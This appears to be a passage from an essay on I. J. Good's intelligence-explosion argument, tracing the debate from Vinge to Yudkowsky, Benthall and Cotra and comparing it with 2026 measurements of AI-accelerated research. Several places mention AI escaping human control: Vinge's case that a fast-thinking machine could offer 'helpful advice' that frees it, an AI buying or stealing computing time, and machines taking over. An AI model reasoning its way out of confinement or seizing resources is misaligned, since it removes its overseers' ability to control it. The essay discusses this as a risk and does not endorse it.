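His view of the consequences changed more. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat found a copy among papers kept by Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good recalled his opening claim that human survival depended on building the machine early, and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

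Barrat calls this a U-turn. Good did reverse the essay's opening sentence, but he had already allowed for a bad outcome in 1958 and in the essay itself. In 1998 he added that people might build the machine even if they expected it to end badly, because each country would fear that another would build it first.

### The design and present-day systems

Good was right about the general kind of machine. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural nets, and they run on chips that perform many multiplications at once. They also use ordinary computers to search for information and run programs they have written. The radio transmitters proved unnecessary. Engineers store the strength of each connection as a number in memory, so two units can be connected without a dedicated physical link.

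The trade-off Good described between money and ingenuity also looks perceptive. Developers have improved their models both by making them larger and by finding better designs. The largest models with published sizes have a trillion or more adjustable connections. If each connection counts as a component, these models fall between Good's well-designed machine and his careless one in size.

Good's learning rule is quite different from the one used today. In his net, each connection changes by chance, depending on its own recent use. Developers today use gradient descent, which measures the error in the network's output and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering the strength of each connection would reduce it. It then adjusts each strength slightly in that direction. Small steps and a good measure of error turned out to be enough for this to work, although Good had thought that changes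 without an element of chance would be useful only if a very small fraction of the machine was active at a time.

Present-day systems don't learn much like a child either. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, with no teacher to reward it. Reinforcement comes afterwards, when developers reward answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. The models have a good command of ordinary language, as Good said his machine must, but they learned it without the robot body that he thought would help.

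Nobody builds assemblies or subassemblies into these models, and the nearest thing to a subassembly is the model's context, the text it can use when it chooses the next word. Like Good's reciter of π, the model needs more than the latest item to choose the next. But Good's subassemblies fade within seconds or minutes, while a model can directly use a word from many pages earlier.

### The models of late 2026 against Good's definition

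AI has now done things in mathematics that no person had managed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples. One is a computer-checked, AI-assisted advance on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The original Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

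Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how reliably such models do easy things. Their exam has 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

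The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants. The highest score by that standard was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Occasional random errors would produce much of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get all four tries right about 89% of the time. If it always failed the same 3% of families and no others, its consistency score would stay at 97%. The top five models got at least one right answer in four tries on every family, so they could do all these kinds of task, but not dependably.

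The exam probably makes the models look worse at easy questions than they are in general, because at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. People have already lost their lead on SimpleBench, a text test of everyday reasoning with more than 200 questions, including many trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7%, from only nine people, and its makers have now crossed out their statement that this score beat every model they had tested.

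Vision remains the main weakness. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Good was therefore right that the abilities people share with apes would be hard to build. But he seems to have expected those abilities to come first, whereas AI has proved famous theorems before learning to count mugs reliably.

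Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. No model tested in late 2026 meets it, because a careful adult can still read a neon sign more reliably than the best of them. This does not rule out an intelligence explosion, since a model could be excellent at designing machines even if it made mistakes when counting mugs.

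## The dispute over the intelligence explosion, 1993 to 2026

Later writers mostly used the paragraph on the intelligence explosion from Good's essay and ignored his theory of the brain. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought that paragraph to a new audience in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called the arrival of this intelligence the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future would no longer work.

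### One paragraph for the whole essay

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in full, including the condition about control, and followed it with Good's forecast that the machine would be built before 2000. The two passages are far apart in Good's essay, but Vinge separated them with only an ellipsis. Someone who knew Good only through Vinge would have seen the argument and the date, but not what kind of machine Good had in mind.

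Vinge thought that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought it impractical to confine one. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors gets about 19,000 years of thought for each week of theirs, which should be enough to come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set it free. This argument weakens the control condition, which relies on the machine's own advice.

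Two of the best-known later treatments dropped the condition. The philosopher David Chalmers, in 2010, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), both ended the quotation at "need ever make", as History of Information did. Both writers considered the problem of control, and Yudkowsky added in a footnote that whether a powerful AI would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. But the shortened quotation makes Good look as if he had promised a last invention unconditionally.

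El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, went further and quoted Good as writing "far beyond the human level in all respects", citing page 33, but the phrase does not appear in the essay.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers split the argument into three premises. He used "AI" for a system at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will be AI+; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He added the proviso that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. This version makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Bowden's objection concerns the second premise, and in his paragraph Good defends the third.

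Chalmers also supplied a step that Good had skipped, by arguing that a machine better than people at design can design something better than itself. He reasoned that if people design the first AI+, then the AI+, as a better designer, can improve on what they made, which is the AI+ itself. He said the same reasoning applies to its successor.

Chalmers relied on his "proportionality thesis" for the size of the gains. Yudkowsky quotes the 2012 version, in which a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Taken literally, this means that a machine five points better than its designer can build one five points better than itself. Intelligence then rises without limit, but by a steady five points a round, which is an explosion only if each round takes less time than the last. If the thesis instead means equal percentage increases,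 the gains grow with each round.

Chalmers described a separate process, the "speed explosion", in which shorter rounds can be enough by themselves. Suppose processor speeds double every two years, and human-level programs running on those processors take over the design work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, but perhaps not before the programs had outpaced human designers.

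### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI or its owners used the results of its intellectual work to make better algorithms or faster computers, he wanted to know how much more work the improved AI would do than in the round before.

He illustrated the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, but warned that he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have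 doubled every tenth of a second.

The same arithmetic applies to rounds of improvement. Suppose the first round yields a gain of 1 and each later round yields a fixed multiple of the previous gain.

| Each gain, compared with the last | Total after 10 rounds | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 times | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1.2 times | 26 | 187 | about 45,500 |

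With a multiple of 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, and with 0.9 it never exceeds 10. With 1.2 it grows without limit. Good's argument does not establish which row is right, and the multiple may also start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out.

Yudkowsky described three positions. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance takes many times more computing than the last, so returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. A million units of work produce a gain of 6 (in base-10 logarithms). Adding those 6 units to the million and repeating the process raises the gain only to about 6.000003, so growth almost stops after the first round. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* stays slightly above 1, as he thought it had for the world economy. In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

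He favoured the third partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that this argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Its evidence also comes from natural selection, and engineers who understand little of how their systems work may face quite different difficulties.

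### Growth across an economy

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, a single AI would matter little beside an economy of more than seven billion people, and most improvements to the AI would come from outside it. Hanson still expected fast growth. He predicted that the world economy would double in between a month and a year, compared with about twenty years at 3.5% growth. The disagreement was over whether one machine or project could get far ahead of everyone else.

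Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a poor guide. Agriculture, science and computers all made people richer, but nobody could spend the proceeds on a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself. His argument is a good reason to expect a break with past growth patterns, but it does not show that one project would keep the benefits to itself.

By 2026, AI progress fitted neither picture neatly. A few companies built the most capable models, so progress was far more concentrated than the economy as a whole, but these companies still depended on outside suppliers for chips and electricity. Hanson's point also affects the control condition, because if many companies are advancing at about the same pace, the docility of the first ultraintelligent machine would do little to ensure that the others are docile too.

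### Limits from data and hardware

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, took on the version in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

If the system works on itself, the effort *O* rises with its intelligence *I*, and growth is exponential if *R* stays constant. Benthall pointed out that *R* might rise too, because a system finds the easy improvements first. In the simplest case, *O* equals *I* and *I* starts at 1. With *R* fixed at 1, intelligence passes 22,000 after ten units of time. If *R* also equals *I*, *O* and *R* cancel, and intelligence reaches only 11 in the same time.

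He then tried to show that recalcitrance would be high, using prediction as a test case. A system that predicts by Bayes' theorem can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can change its prior, the probabilities it starts with, but this is useful only if it has learned something new. It can also get better data, which requires interacting with the world. So a system that only rewrites its own software soon runs out of ways to improve, and must get hardware and data from outside to go further.

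Benthall accepted that this was not decisive. A ceiling matters only if it is low, and nobody knows how far present systems are from perfect use of the data they have. An AI also need not stay on its original hardware. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it buys or steals time on other computers. In mathematics and programming, a model can produce useful new data by attempting problems and keeping the answers that pass a check. Benthall's argument is stronger for subjects such as medicine, where an experiment may take months however clever the experimenter is.

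### A formal bar to designing something cleverer

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, offered a mathematical reason for doubt. He used the ordinal numbers, which continue counting past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and larger ordinals. Computer programs can represent a great many of these ordinals. Alexander measured an agent's intelligence by how far up the sequence it can recognize such programs as correct.

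Suppose that machine A designs machine B. A knows B's code and knows that B believes no mathematical falsehoods. A can then write a program that lists every ordinal B recognizes, and can be sure that the program represents a genuine ordinal above them all. A therefore recognizes a larger ordinal than any B recognizes, so B is less intelligent than its designer. A chain of such designs must also end, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

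The proof assumes that the designer has the machine's complete code and knows that all its mathematical beliefs are true. Companies have the complete code of their models but do not know that the models' mathematical beliefs are all true, so the theorem does not apply to them. Alexander noted that it also would not apply if two machines each wrote part of a third and kept their part secret, because neither would know the whole code. He concluded only that an explosion is not a "foregone conclusion".

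Alexander's agents also have unlimited time to think, so his measure ignores speed. A programmer who knows a chess program's code could in principle work out its every move by hand, but still loses to it. Machines could far surpass people in the same way without ever ranking above them on Alexander's scale. The theorem may matter more for control, because a machine that insisted on knowing its successor's code and being certain that the successor was mathematically truthful could build only a successor less intelligent than itself, by this measure.

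### Scarce computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use expensive chips. A million tireless AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for a computer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this would mean under a simple assumption from economics, that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally and can partly replace each other:

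pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace. Scarce chips thus slow the feedback considerably without stopping it.

Models improve through new discoveries and through the use of more computing power in training. If each source supplied half of earlier progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, discovery must go three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. That takes nine times (3²) the labour. Ajeya Cotra estimated that doubling the rate would take four to nine times the labour at the start, and perhaps ten times after several months, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

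However, the formula assumes the most important point, that extra labour always helps. If every promising idea needs a large training run that nobody can shrink, past some number of researchers the rest have nothing to do, and the feedback stops until more chips arrive. But better researchers might waste fewer runs, or find small experiments that predict the results of large ones. Whether extra labour keeps helping depends on how AI research works, which a formula cannot settle.

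### Sixty years without an instance

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi argued from history against Good's explosion, writing that there had been "exactly zero instances" of it in sixty years. He said that attempts at self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had conceived every major new design. He also cited falling returns on research spending, which had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

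The MMLU figures are weak evidence because scores cannot go above 100, so gains had to shrink as models approached it. Sixty years without an explosion is also weak evidence against Good, because his explosion starts with an ultraintelligent machine and nobody had built one. El Louadi had a better case against people who expected runaway improvement from the models of 2025, but measurements from 2026 have made that part of his paper out of date.

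### The measurements of 2026

The most detailed measurement is of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

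The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

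Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed that analysis too. The missing analysis may have been the most useful part for the dispute over Good's argument. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

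Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

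OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development".

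The agents' success rate does not measure how much they speed up research. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would take 54% of the time and go about 1.85 times as fast. In practice, the agents take time, people have to check their work, and the tasks that researchers choose to hand over may be the easier ones. The doubling since March shows that the agents are improving quickly, but it does not show that OpenAI's research is going twice as fast.

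By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. On November 29, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

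Both statements may be true. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google's systems help to design, tune and debug their successors and to generate training data, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. AI can do much of that work without greatly shortening the whole process if a slower step limits the pace. The four Gemini 4 models that Google released between October 13 and November 18 do not settle the question, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

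### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

Fermi's pile also helps explain why METR's result is hard to interpret. Each time the team pulled the control rod out a little, the neutron level rose and then steadied, until the last pull took *k* above 1. A pile with a *k* of 0.5 doubles the output of a steady neutron source and goes no higher, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

If human researchers take the place of the source, they add one unit of progress in each round. If every unit enables AI to add half a unit in the next round, the pace rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2. If every unit enables AI to add 1.2 units, the pace rises from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps climbing. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the pace after one round in both cases. One would expect progress at twice the old rate both early in an explosion and from feedback that is about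 to level off.

Several measurements in a row would help tell them apart, especially if they accounted for growth in staff and computing power. If the pace rose from two to four to eight times the old one while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for Good's argument. METR has so far compared only one recent period with one earlier period.

Some forecasters already expect the higher path. Cotra calculated that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds, but called this a naive extrapolation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that METR's figures, if right, put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly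 that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, down from more than three quarters seven months earlier.
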